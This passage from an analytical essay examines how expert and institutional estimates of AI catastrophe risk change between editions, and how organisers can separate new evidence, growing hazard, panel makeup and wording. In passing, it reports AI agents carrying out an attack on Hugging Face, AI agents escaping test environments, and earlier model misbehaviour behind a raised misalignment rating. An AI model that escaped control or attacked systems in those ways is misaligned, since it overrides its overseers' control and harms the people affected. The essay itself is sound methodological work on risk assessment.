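Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they think is true. The warning-sign example supports this, since the assessor's average estimate after a year falls from 10% to 8.3% if the danger isn't real and rises to 25.2% if it is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should therefore generally expect to become less worried, and if they grow steadily more worried instead, they have some reason to doubt their original estimate.

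He accepts an important exception, which he credits to Katja Grace of AI Impacts. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so a mile ahead. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. So you can expect to become more worried even though you also expect to survive.

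Estimates of AI risk could rise in a long series of small revisions without any bias. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive, and that catastrophe is possible but unlikely if it does, should become slightly more worried each year that progress continues. Their estimate would fall only after the systems had arrived and proved safe.

The exception explains only modest rises. The waterfall adds two percentage points. A respondent who put the risk at 5% and the chance of HLMI ever arriving at 80% could reach only 6.25% by becoming certain that it would arrive. To reach 10%, they would also have to decide that HLMI was more dangerous than they had thought. The argument also assumes that people can't judge the size of the waterfall before they reach it. Carlsmith expects some early clues about how dangerous advanced AI will be, which could lower an estimate as well as raise it.

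### Objections to Carlsmith

Readers of the essay raised several counterexamples. In one, AI has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe each year until 2050 and no chance afterwards, so a forecaster's estimate falls with every safe year. The rule about averages still holds, because each year there is also a 1% chance that the catastrophe happens and the estimate goes to 100%. The example shows that a good reasoner's estimates can move in a predictable direction, which Carlsmith also accepts.

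Another reader challenges the idea that evidence usually leads towards the truth. When someone forecasts where a random walk will end, half of the steps can move the forecast further from the right answer. The criticism is fair if the idea is meant as a general rule. In any single year, an assessor who is right about AI risk may well see evidence that points the wrong way.

A more serious objection is that slow-moving trends can make reasonable forecasts look systematically wrong. One commenter points to economists' work on interest rates, where market forecasts seem to miss in the same direction year after year. If rates fall and forecasters can't tell whether the fall is temporary, it is reasonable for them to revise only part of the way. If the fall turns out to be permanent, they will have to revise again, and their errors will look predictable in hindsight. They couldn't have predicted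 those errors at the time, because the fall could equally have reversed.

AI progress could easily have misled people in this way. In 2022, people had good reasons to doubt that rapid progress would continue, and each year it did justified another revision. This doesn't refute Carlsmith's principle, but it makes a series of revisions in one direction much weaker evidence that assessors broke it.

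Some people may also deny that they hold a precise probability. Thorstad doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound at present, and Carlsmith suspects that the two of them disagree more about this than about the number. He illustrates the problem by asking for the probability that a potato will be the next US president. A person might say one in 10⁵⁰ and, a moment later, one in 10⁴⁰. The second answer is ten billion times higher, but the person hasn't learned anything and hasn't really been unreasonable. Survey respondents who have never thought about extinction may choose between 1% and 5% in much the same way.

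It's also unclear whether people should defer to their future fears. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more evidence, but he notes that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash today just because they know they will panic on the plane. An expert who becomes more worried after using a new model may understand the danger better or may simply be frightened, and we can't tell which from the higher estimate alone.

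He is also wary of consistency for its own sake. If an old estimate was much too low, the right response is to admit the error and move to a better number at once. Raising it slowly to avoid looking inconsistent would create the kind of correlated revisions that Nordhaus found.

### What capability forecasts can add

Forecasts of AI capability often resolve within a few years, so they can show whether experts were too slow to expect progress. The 2022 forecasting tournament's 38 resolved questions, out of 172, covered AI benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) along with subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

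The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel appears to be underestimating AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) reports that recent benchmark performance suggests the panel's median expert forecast is substantially too low. This fits the pattern of forecast HLMI dates repeatedly moving earlier. The finding is reasonable evidence that many experts have been slow to raise their expectations of AI, but benchmarks tend to improve together, so several missed forecasts may reflect one mistake about the pace of progress.

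Some forecasts have recently moved the other way, toward later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*puts the 2025 estimates for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people, at roughly 2030. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions gave October 2032 for the first general AI system, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The 2030 figure is rounded and covers more than one definition of AGI, so the size of the delay is uncertain.

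Part of that delay may simply reflect the passage of time. If someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year, their median date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later for every year in which AGI doesn't arrive, even if they learn nothing else. Still, forecasters who always reacted too slowly to rapid progress should have kept moving their dates earlier, so the later date is some evidence that any such lag isn't universal or permanent.

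Forecasters can also misjudge when a system will arrive without misjudging how dangerous it will be. If they already thought HLMI was almost certain by 2100, an earlier date adds very little to their estimate of overall risk unless they also think early arrival is more dangerous, which no benchmark result can confirm.

The two errors can push an estimate in opposite directions. Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2022 that models as capable as those of 2026 would not arrive until 2035, and gave such models a 20% chance of killing a million people in their first year. The models arrived nine years early, which is a reason to expect later systems sooner. If the models' first year passes without such a disaster, the forecaster has reason to think they overestimated the danger at that level of capability. The forecaster's next estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 could reasonably be higher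 or lower than the last.

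## Dividing a rise among its causes

Statistical tests are of little use for a series with only three or four editions. An assessor can still find out why a figure rose from the last edition by changing one thing at a time and seeing how much the answer changes. This requires extra answers from the panel, most of which the organisers can collect only while preparing the new edition.

### The procedure, with an invented example

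Suppose a panel gave the AI systems of 2024 a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. In 2026 a larger panel answers a reworded question and gives that year's systems 12%. All the figures in this example are invented. To divide the seven-point rise, the organisers take four steps:

1. They ask the members of the 2024 panel the 2024 question about the systems of 2026. The answer is 8%.
2. They add the new members and ask everyone the same old question. The answer is 9%.
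3. They give the enlarged panel the new wording. The answer is 12%.
4. They return to the 2024 members and the old question, and ask them to rate the systems of 2024 again with everything known in 2026. The answer is 6%.

| What changed | Ratings compared | Points | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date, for the same systems | 5% and 6% | 1 | Evidence accumulation |
| The systems, on the same date | 6% and 8% | 2 | Hazard change |
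| The panel | 8% and 9% | 1 | Composition |
| The wording | 9% and 12% | 3 | Wording |

Of the seven-point rise, four points come from changes in method and three from the passage of time. Two of those three come from more dangerous systems and one from new evidence. Someone who saw only the two published figures would think the danger itself had more than doubled.

Some members of the 2024 panel will have left by 2026, so the organisers should compare only the people who answered both times and recalculate the 2024 figure for them. If those people had averaged 4% in 2024, the passage of time would account for four points instead of three, and the departures would have lowered the figure by one point.

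For the wording step, randomly giving each half of the panel a different version is better than asking everyone both, because someone who has just said 9% may repeat it to seem consistent. AI Impacts already assigns its three extinction wordings at random.

Each step also has a margin of error. If 40 people answer twice and the changes in their answers have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of the average change is 6 / √40, or about 0.95 points. A rise of three points would be larger than chance usually produces, but a rise of one point wouldn't.

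### What re-rating can separate

Re-rating means using today's evidence or method to reassess something an earlier edition assessed, such as an old AI system. The system stays the same while knowledge changes, roughly as a given amount of warming stays the same on the IPCC's temperature axis.

The question has to specify the circumstances of 2024 as well as the systems. If panellists imagine a 2024 model being used by the criminals of 2026, who have had two more years of practice, the figure for evidence will include part of the change in hazard.

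Panellists also know that the systems of 2024 didn't cause a catastrophe, which is weak evidence that the risk was low. A year without catastrophe has a 95% chance if the risk was 5% and a 90% chance if it was 10%, so it favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.06. Panellists may give it far more weight than that, which would make their re-rating too low.

The one point in the example can be attributed to new evidence only if the panel's standards stayed the same. The members may have learned nothing new about the 2024 systems and simply become harsher judges. The organisers can ask each member which findings changed their assessment. If nobody can name one, a change in standards is the more likely cause.

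This problem affects the hazard figure less, because in 2026 the panel rates both sets of systems by the same standards. Suppose harsher standards multiply every rating by 1.2, which would explain the whole move from 5% to 6%. By the old standards, the 2026 systems would have scored about 6.7% (8 / 1.2), so the change in hazard would account for 1.7 points instead of two.

### Why the order of the steps matters

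The organisers in the example changed the panel before they changed the wording. Suppose they also asked only the 2024 members the reworded question, and those members answered 10%.

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 members | 8% | 10% |
| Enlarged panel | 9% | 12% |

If the panel changes first, the new panel adds one point and the new wording adds three. If the wording changes first, each adds two. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the new members react more strongly to the new wording than the old members do.

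*Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) notes that theory gives no reason to prefer one order over another, and that a popular solution is to average over all of them. Here that gives 1.5 points for composition and 2.5 for wording. The average is closely related to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff according to what each player adds. With three changes instead of two, the number of possible orders rises from two to six, and the organisers would need answers for eight combinations.

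If an effect is positive in one order and negative in the other, averaging the two hides how large both effects were. For example, a new wording might raise the old members' answer by three points and lower the enlarged panel's by three. The average effect would be zero, even though the wording changed both answers. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) discusses this problem for a method that economists use to explain gaps between groups.

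Another solution is to report the joint effect separately. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) illustrates this with instant coffee, which requires both powder and water. It makes little sense to credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever ingredient went in last. In the earlier example, the new members alone add one point, the new wording alone adds two, and the remaining point comes from the combination. Reporting the joint effect separately is probably the better choice for a published assessment, because readers can see that the two changes interacted.

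Neither solution works fully for the passage of time. Nobody can now find out how the 2024 panel would have answered the new wording in 2024. Nor did anyone rate the systems of 2026 with only the evidence of 2024, so the organisers can't check whether new evidence matters more for newer systems. They have to measure the effect of time by asking the old members the old question. If they drop that question, they can't separate the effect of time from the effect of the new wording.

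### Forecasts of one future event

A rise in ratings of current systems can be split between hazard and evidence because each edition rates a different set of systems, and the panel can rate the older set again with today's evidence. A forecast of extinction by 2100 concerns the same event in every edition, so a 2022 panel that reassessed it with today's evidence would just produce today's forecast, which wouldn't show how much of the rise came from each cause.

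Forecasters can give reasons for a revision, and the organisers can sort those reasons into changes in the world and discoveries about it. But few people could say how many points each reason contributed to the revision.

A more practical approach is to divide the forecast into the chance that HLMI arrives and the chance of catastrophe if it does. Suppose the chance of arrival by 2100 rises from 70% to 90%, and the chance of catastrophe given arrival rises from 10% to 12%. The overall risk rises from 7% to 10.8%. The order matters here too:

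| | Due to arrival | Due to danger given arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival changes first | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Danger changes first | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Average | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |

This shows which belief moved, but it doesn't show whether the danger grew or the forecasters learned more about it.

### Earthquake hazard maps

Seismologists routinely divide a change in assessed hazard among its causes. A national seismic hazard model estimates how strongly the ground is likely to shake at each place over a period such as 50 years. When New Zealand revised its model in 2022, the estimates rose by 50% or more on average, according to GNS Science's *Aotearoa New Zealand's earthquake resilience boosted by release of new hazard model* (2022). The project's leader attributed the increase to better knowledge of how earthquakes behave and better science and computing.

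One of the model's two main components estimates where and how often earthquakes of each size occur, and the other estimates how hard they shake the ground. In *Hazard Sensitivities Associated with Ground-Motion Characterization Modeling*, Bora, Bradley and colleagues (2024) first replaced only the shaking component and kept the earthquake rates from 2010. The calculated hazard rose across the whole country. They then replaced the earthquake rates as well.

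The new shaking component caused most of the change in high-hazard areas such as Wellington, while the new earthquake rates mattered more in low-hazard areas. Bora and colleagues point out that the effect of changing one component always depends on which version of the other they use, so the order of the changes matters, as in the panel example. *New Zealand National Seismic Hazard Model Revision 2022* (Bora, 2024) further divides the changes by type of earthquake source.

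Some parts of the revision lowered the estimates. An adjustment for how shaking fades in the north-west of the North Island cut the calculated hazard there by 20–30%. The overall rise is therefore smaller than the increases alone would have produced. In an AI risk assessment, better safeguards can similarly offset the added risk from a more dangerous model.

The researchers also had to convert the older model's results before comparing them, because that model used the stronger of two horizontal directions of shaking and the newer ones used a different measure. They could match the old soil categories to the new measurements only approximately.

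The United States does something similar. *The 2018 update of the US National Seismic Hazard Model* (Petersen, Shumway and colleagues, 2021) reports how each new input changed the results from the 2014 edition. Adding recent earthquakes and correcting older records left estimates for most places about the same, but raised some local estimates by as much as 80% and lowered others by as much as 60%. New models of shaking and local ground conditions in the central and eastern states changed estimates there by up to 64% in either direction. *The 2023 U.S. 50-state National Seismic Hazard Model* (2024) repeats the comparison for the next edition.

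AI assessors can copy the practice only in part. Seismologists can rerun the old component, but a panel can't reproduce its 2024 judgment because it can't forget what it has learned since. The underlying earthquake hazard also changes very little in a decade, so seismologists can attribute nearly all of the revision to new data and methods. AI assessors also have to separate out any growth in the danger itself, which is the hardest part. Even seismologists can't fully separate the effects of data and methods, because a new shaking model combines new data with new methods.

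### How METR scored old models again

METR has applied a similar approach to AI capability. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026, it introduced Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved the tests to different software. It then rescored 14 of its 33 earlier models.

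When METR rescored the models, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, although none of the models had changed. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for recent models made progress look faster, and the doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, with a small share from the software.

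METR tested OpenAI's o3 with every combination of tasks and software, which gives a real example of the problem of order. The table shows o3's time horizon in minutes.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The total rise is 25 minutes. If the tasks change first, they add 22 minutes and the software adds three. If the software changes first, it subtracts 16 minutes and the tasks add 41. On average, the tasks add 31.5 minutes and the software subtracts 6.5, but the software's effect changes sign depending on the order. The uncertainty ranges are very wide, so chance may explain part of this difference. Still, METR found that o3 did significantly better with the old software on the old tasks.

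*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, calls METR's faster estimates of AI progress the most relevant news. It describes growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. But the old tasks had already given a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which is also about tenfold a year. Most of the contrast therefore comes from looking at a more recent period and would have appeared without any rescoring.

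The results changed again in March, without any new tests, when METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted curves to the data. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Defensible choices about the analysis matter even more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over seven. METR also found that counting all of that model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes would lower its estimated horizon to nine hours, despite improving its record, because the fitted curve would become steeper.

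METR left out some older models because they were no longer publicly available. Anyone who wants to re-rate today's systems in two years will need continued access to them, or at least detailed records of how they behaved.

### How much the panel's membership matters

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with AI expertise and found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned. One of these ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. People who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

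The differences between professions were larger. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A panel of one safety researcher for every nine academics would average 3.1. If the next panel were 40% safety researchers and 60% academics, the average would fall to about 2.6 even if nobody changed their mind.

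The survey can't show that learning about AI safety makes people worried, since worried people may read more about it. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most came through the fellowship that supported the study. Two other surveys didn't find the same pattern. AI Impacts found the same 5% median among people who had thought little about the subject, and at the Harvard event, prior familiarity had no significant relationship with the audience's initial risk estimates.

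One explanation is that Field tested knowledge of specialist terms, which mostly picks out people who chose to study the danger. The other two surveys asked people how much they had thought, heard or read about the subject, which also picks out many who looked into it and weren't convinced.

How organisers recruit a panel also determines whether they can repeat it. For the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, Saeri and colleagues required either two years of relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They could track responses for only two recruitment channels, through which they invited 826 people, and 163 of those completed the survey. The remaining 109 of the 272 experts came through other channels. A later team could use the same entry rules and still assemble a rather different panel.

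### What an hour of argument did

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026, before and after an event of about an hour, on the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the study with the physicist Greg Kestin, gave a short talk on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and afterward the audience asked questions.

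The researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 people, out of 129 who answered beforehand and 113 who answered afterwards. The mean estimate among these 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
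| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

AI didn't become more dangerous during that hour, so a change in the hazard can't explain the rise. The pattern fits newcomers learning arguments that more experienced people had already considered. It would also fit social pressure, if newcomers were more easily swayed by a speaker who had just argued for a high number. The poll's anonymity would have reduced that pressure but not removed it. The second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

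These results also complicate dividing a rise among its causes. If a panel had four very familiar members for every one who knew a little, the event would have raised its estimate by 4.8 points at the rates in the table. With the proportions reversed, the rise would have been 10.2 points. A panel's membership therefore affects both its starting estimate and how much that estimate changes in response to news.

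### Vivid incidents and earlier figures

Field also tested whether a vivid text changes experts' minds more than a dry one. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages, which included an emotional account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and an ordinary technology article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got past that stage, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

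A real incident may affect people much more than a reading does. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, suggests that the two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack may be remembered as the time when fears of AI catastrophe entered public awareness. The attack was vivid, and it also showed what hundreds of agents could do together. If an expert became more worried in August, both the vividness and the new information may have contributed.

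An assessor could help separate the effects of vividness and evidence by asking the same people soon after an incident and again a year later, when the news coverage has died down. The part of the rise due to vividness should fade, while the part due to evidence should remain unless something contradicts it. Seismologists have an easier task because their model has fixed rules for how a new earthquake changes the estimate.

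Earlier published figures could instead hold estimates in place, because people who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay near it, which psychologists call anchoring. No study seems to have tested how much AI risk assessors anchor on previous results, though they have plenty of chances to see them. AI Impacts links to its past surveys in its invitations, although it says the linked documents don't emphasise extinction. News reports such as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* repeat the Delphi study's main figures, so members of a later panel may already know them.

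Anchoring can also raise an estimate. After AI Impacts published a median of 10%, a researcher who would otherwise have said 2% might feel that 5% was the lowest respectable answer. An assessor could measure the effect by showing the previous result to a random half of the panel.

### Pressures that lower estimates

Several other influences lower assessed risk. The Harvard study notes that AI researchers' choice of career, and their intuition that the technical problems are solvable, may bias them towards low estimates. Career choice could have this effect because people who think AI could end in catastrophe have a reason to leave the field, while researchers who stay are motivated to believe that it won't.

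Concern for reputation can push risk estimates up or down. Field describes online debate about AI risk as increasingly tribal, with "doomer" used as an insult. A researcher who fears that label may give a lower number or avoid the subject. Anonymous surveys should reduce this problem, but public reports name their writers.

Assessors may also lower their risk estimates as they get used to failures. If AI agents repeatedly escape their test environments without killing anyone, assessors may start to treat such escapes as routine. Some reassurance would be reasonable, because each harmless escape is weak evidence that escapes are survivable. But if the next agents are much more capable, the earlier escapes provide little evidence about the danger they pose.

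These pressures affect a trend only when they change between editions. If a bias towards low estimates weakens because worry has become more respectable, reported risk will rise, and the procedure will attribute the rise to evidence even though greater candour caused it.

### What the AI series allow

None of the published series on AI risk has the answers needed for the whole procedure.

| Series | Same people, same question | Change of panel | Change of wording | Re-rating of earlier systems |
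|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | No separate results for people who answered twice | Partly, by venue and background | Yes, from random assignment | Doesn't apply to a forecast |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Yes for AI's impact, not yet for catastrophe | Possible in later waves | Possible in later waves | Doesn't apply to a forecast |
| Delphi study | Only between rounds of one edition | Needs a second edition | Needs a second edition | Doesn't apply to a forecast |
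| International AI Safety Report | No ratings to compare | Unknown | Partly, by applying old definitions to new evidence | Possible, though nobody has done it systematically |
| Anthropic's misalignment rating | Unclear who judged each edition | Unknown | Partly, from two reports in February 2026 | In effect, in August 2026 |
| METR's time horizons | Doesn't apply to tests | Doesn't apply to tests | Yes, for tasks and software | Yes for 14 models, but only for capability |

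The question and the list of venues stayed the same while the AI Impacts figure rose from 5% to 10%. That leaves the passage of time and differences in who replied as possible causes, and the published figures don't separate them.

AI Impacts could better estimate the effect of changes in who responded by reweighting its 2024 answers to match the 2023 mix of respondents. Suppose, for illustration, that people with a particular interest in the subject gave a mean of 30% in 2024 and everyone else gave 16%. If the interested group had grown from 10.3% to 15.5% of respondents, the 2024 mean would be 18.2%. With the 2023 mix it would be 17.4%, so composition would explain about 0.7 points, a third of the actual rise in the mean. Reweighting can correct only for characteristics that the survey records, so a shift in respondents' unrecorded attitudes would still look like an effect of time.

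Anthropic's August report comes closest to a re-rating of risk, because it covered models that the company had already rated in June, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Most of the rise from "very low" to "low" came from accumulated evidence, since the misbehaviour behind it predated the June rating. Some came from changed judgement, in the decision to be cautious. The comparison isn't exact, because the August rating covered more models. Anthropic also gave its ratings in words, so the rise can't be measured in points.

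The Forecasting Research Institute is in the best position to divide a rise in forecast risk among its causes, because it can ask the same forecasters again how likely a catastrophe is under slow and rapid AI progress. If it also asked how likely each pace is, it could show how much of any rise came from expecting faster progress and how much from thinking progress at a given pace is more dangerous.

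## Designing an assessment cycle whose results can be compared

The organisers of an assessment have to plan for comparison before the first edition, because they cannot later ask a 2024 panel the question that would explain a rise in reported risk in 2026. At that stage they decide how often to assess, whom to ask, what to keep the same and how soon to publish. The bodies that already assess AI have made these choices very differently.

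### Existing timetables

The IPCC has the slowest timetable, with a cycle of five to seven years according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School. The United Nations panel on AI must produce one report a year and may add thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary, under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

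Two sets of rules include timetables for developers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, a law signed in September 2025, covers companies that train the largest models.

| Cycle | Interval or trigger | Main obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Five to seven years | Few editions, with new authors and procedures |
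| International AI Safety Report | About a year, with two Key Updates in late 2025 | No ratings, and a changing scope |
| UN panel | Yearly report, plus briefs when the panel chooses | Only a preliminary report so far |
| AI Impacts survey | 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Different respondents, and late results |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Monthly waves | No repeat yet of the catastrophe questions |
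| Anthropic's policy | Risk report every three to six months, and a system card with each major model | New models and changing definitions |
| EU Code of Practice | Report before release; update when the safety argument weakens, and normally every six months for a company's most capable models | Full reports go to the EU's AI Office |
| SB 53 | Public report at release; summary of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The regular summaries go to a state agency |

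Under the two legal timetables, companies produce many assessments that outsiders can't compare. A company could rate its risk four times a year with the same method and send every rating to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public would still have no series of ratings to compare.

### How often to assess

The best interval between assessments depends on how fast the danger changes. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, the length would grow 3.3- to 8-fold in a year and, even at the slower rate, more than a thousandfold in six years. A six-year, IPCC-style cycle would therefore skip most of the systems people used between assessments. By comparison, the planet warmed by only about 0.19°C between the last two IPCC assessments.

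The International AI Safety Report introduced Key Updates because even a year between reports was too long. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) dates the second one to 25 November, only about two months before the next full report.

But a short interval makes each change harder to distinguish from chance. In a survey the size of AI Impacts', the mean has to move by about two points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If researchers' average estimate rose by one point a year, a comparison of consecutive yearly editions would usually not reveal it. Between monthly editions, the rise would be less than a tenth of a point.

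Frequent editions are still useful when an analyst studies many of them together. Testing whether one revision predicts the next requires about 18 editions if the correlation is 0.5. A yearly cycle would take 17 years to produce them, and a quarterly cycle a little over four. Frequent editions also help to date a change by showing whether estimates rose before or after an incident.

Experts won't answer a long survey every month for years. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore changes the subject from wave to wave, but this means it still rarely repeats any one question. For AI, a yearly edition with a quarterly poll of three or four anchor questions seems a reasonable compromise. The poll would take each expert a few minutes, and the yearly edition could collect their reasons.

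### Fixed dates and event triggers

In its July report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed possible subjects for thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and how well governance works. Its first brief instead assessed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel released the brief on 21 September as an "advance unedited version", about two months after the attack became public.

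The brief was a good use of an event trigger, because governments were meeting in New York that week and the panel's next yearly report wasn't due until 2027. It also separated its findings about the incident from what more capable agents might do later, and it did not predict a severe loss of control.

A series of such briefs would be a poor guide to the trend, though. Suppose a panel normally puts a risk at 10%. After an incident its estimate jumps to 14%, then falls steadily back to 10% over six months. With one incident a year, the panel's estimate averages 11%. A body that publishes a scheduled first edition and then reports only after incidents will publish 10%, 14%, 14% and 14%. Its readers will see a large and lasting rise, although the panel returns to its original estimate every year.

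A trigger can also favour one kind of news. The EU Code requires a company to update its report when it has reason to think its argument for acceptable risk no longer holds. That is sensible for safety, but good news doesn't trigger an update in the same way, so nearly all updates made for this reason will report bad news. The six-monthly update partly corrects this because it is due whether the news is good or bad.

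Developers time most of their reports to model releases. This gives governments the assessment when they need it, but each edition covers a different system and its date depends on the company's plans. A company that releases four models in one year and one in the next will publish fewer warnings in the second year even if its models have become more dangerous.

Organisers can publish both scheduled editions and editions prompted by incidents if they use only the scheduled ones for the trend. In an edition that follows an incident, they should give the latest scheduled rating beside the new one. They should then repeat the same question in the next scheduled edition to see whether any increase lasted.

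### Whether to keep the same panel

A retained panel measures a change more precisely than two fresh samples because most of the differences between people cancel out. Someone who generally gives high numbers will give them in both editions. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of people's answers and *r* the correlation between a person's answers in two editions. With *n* new people in each edition, the variance of the measured change is

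2σ² / n

With the same *m* people in both editions, it is

2σ² (1 − r) / m

The two are equal when *m* = (1 − *r*)*n*. If the correlation is 0.7, a retained panel needs 30% as many respondents per edition.

The table uses the 23-point standard deviation from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The third design replaces a quarter of the panel in each edition.

| Design | Respondents per edition | Standard error of the change | Standard error of each edition's mean |
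|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 1,000 | 1.03 points | 0.73 points |
| Retained panel | 300 | 1.03 points | 1.33 points |
| Rotating panel | 475 | 1.03 points | 1.06 points |

The smaller panels are equally good at measuring the change but worse at measuring the level, so a large fresh sample is better for an organisation that mainly wants to know what researchers believe this year. The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, since no panel seems to have published the same people's answers to a catastrophe question from two editions. If it were 0.3, a retained panel would need 70% as many people as a fresh sample.

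A panel loses much of its advantage in sample size over a longer period, because people leave. The Delphi study of 24 AI risks lost 21% of its experts in about three months. If a panel loses 20% of its members each year, the organisers must start with 375 people to have 300 who answer two consecutive yearly editions. To have 300 who answer both the first edition and one five years later, they must start with about 915, almost as many as each fresh sample needs. People's answers five years apart will probably also be less closely correlated than answers one year apart, which would weaken the comparison further.

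Drop-out can bias the result as well as make it less precise. Suppose half of 300 panellists put a risk at 5% and half at 15%, giving a mean of 10%. If a fifth of the less worried half leave, the mean rises to about 10.6% without anyone changing their answer. Comparing only the people who answered twice removes this error. It doesn't show how the people who left would have revised their estimates, and those who lost interest may have been the ones growing less worried.

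Habituation is harder to correct. Panellists who answer the same question every year may remember their last answer and repeat it. They may also read more about AI risk because they are on the panel, and their opinions will then stop resembling those of other researchers. At the Harvard event, newcomers to the subject changed their estimates much more than people who knew it well. A panel of newcomers could change in a similar way over the first few editions, and the change would look like a trend in expert opinion.

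A panel can also become less representative of the field over time. By 2030, people who were leading researchers in 2025 may have retired, moved into management or stopped working with the newest systems, and their replacements would not have been invited. Even if every member kept responding, the panel would measure how one group's views changed, which could differ a good deal from how the field's views changed.

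A rotating panel deals with most of these problems at a moderate cost. The United States uses one to measure unemployment, and about three quarters of the households in its monthly survey also took part the month before. An AI panel would replace a quarter of its members in each edition, so the organisers could compare newcomers' estimates with those of longer-serving members. If newcomers average 10% and people in their fourth edition average 14%, either habituation or drop-out is distorting the series, and the organisers can look for the cause before they announce a rise.

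Bodies that write reports face the same choice. Minkara, writing for the United Nations Information Center in Washington, gives the UN panel members' term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, so all 40 terms end on the same day. The panel should be fairly consistent until then, but the General Assembly could replace every member at once, and a graver report in 2029 might reflect only the change of writers. Staggered terms would have kept some members in place through each change.

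### Anchor questions

Anchor questions should be short and few, so that nobody is tempted to cut them. For AI, a useful set would include the chance of a defined catastrophe by a fixed date, the chance of that catastrophe within the next 20 years, the chance that HLMI arrives by the fixed date, and the chance of catastrophe if it does. Comparing answers to the first two questions shows how the passage of time affects the estimates. Answers to the last two show whether a rise comes from expecting HLMI sooner or from expecting it to be more dangerous.

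Earlier questions can affect the answers to later ones, so identical wording isn't quite enough. AI Impacts asks about extinction or disempowerment at the end of its survey and has added a few questions over the years. It also randomly varies whether respondents read about everyday harms such as misinformation before they see extinction mentioned as an example. Random assignment within an edition keeps the groups comparable, but new material placed before an anchor question could still shift everyone's answers. Putting anchor questions first and new ones after them is safer.

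Recruitment also needs a basis for comparison between surveys. To raise its response rate, AI Impacts has tried different payments and made many small changes to how it contacts researchers. These are reasonable improvements, but a higher payment may attract busier or less interested people. Organisers can check whether a new payment changes the answers by offering the old one to a random part of the sample.

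Assessments written in prose can reuse the same definitions each time, as surveys reuse the same questions. The UN panel's brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. If agents escaped and people stopped them two days later, the escape might count under the first definition but not the second. Bengio has a leading role in both series, so a shared definition should be fairly easy to agree on.

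### The scale

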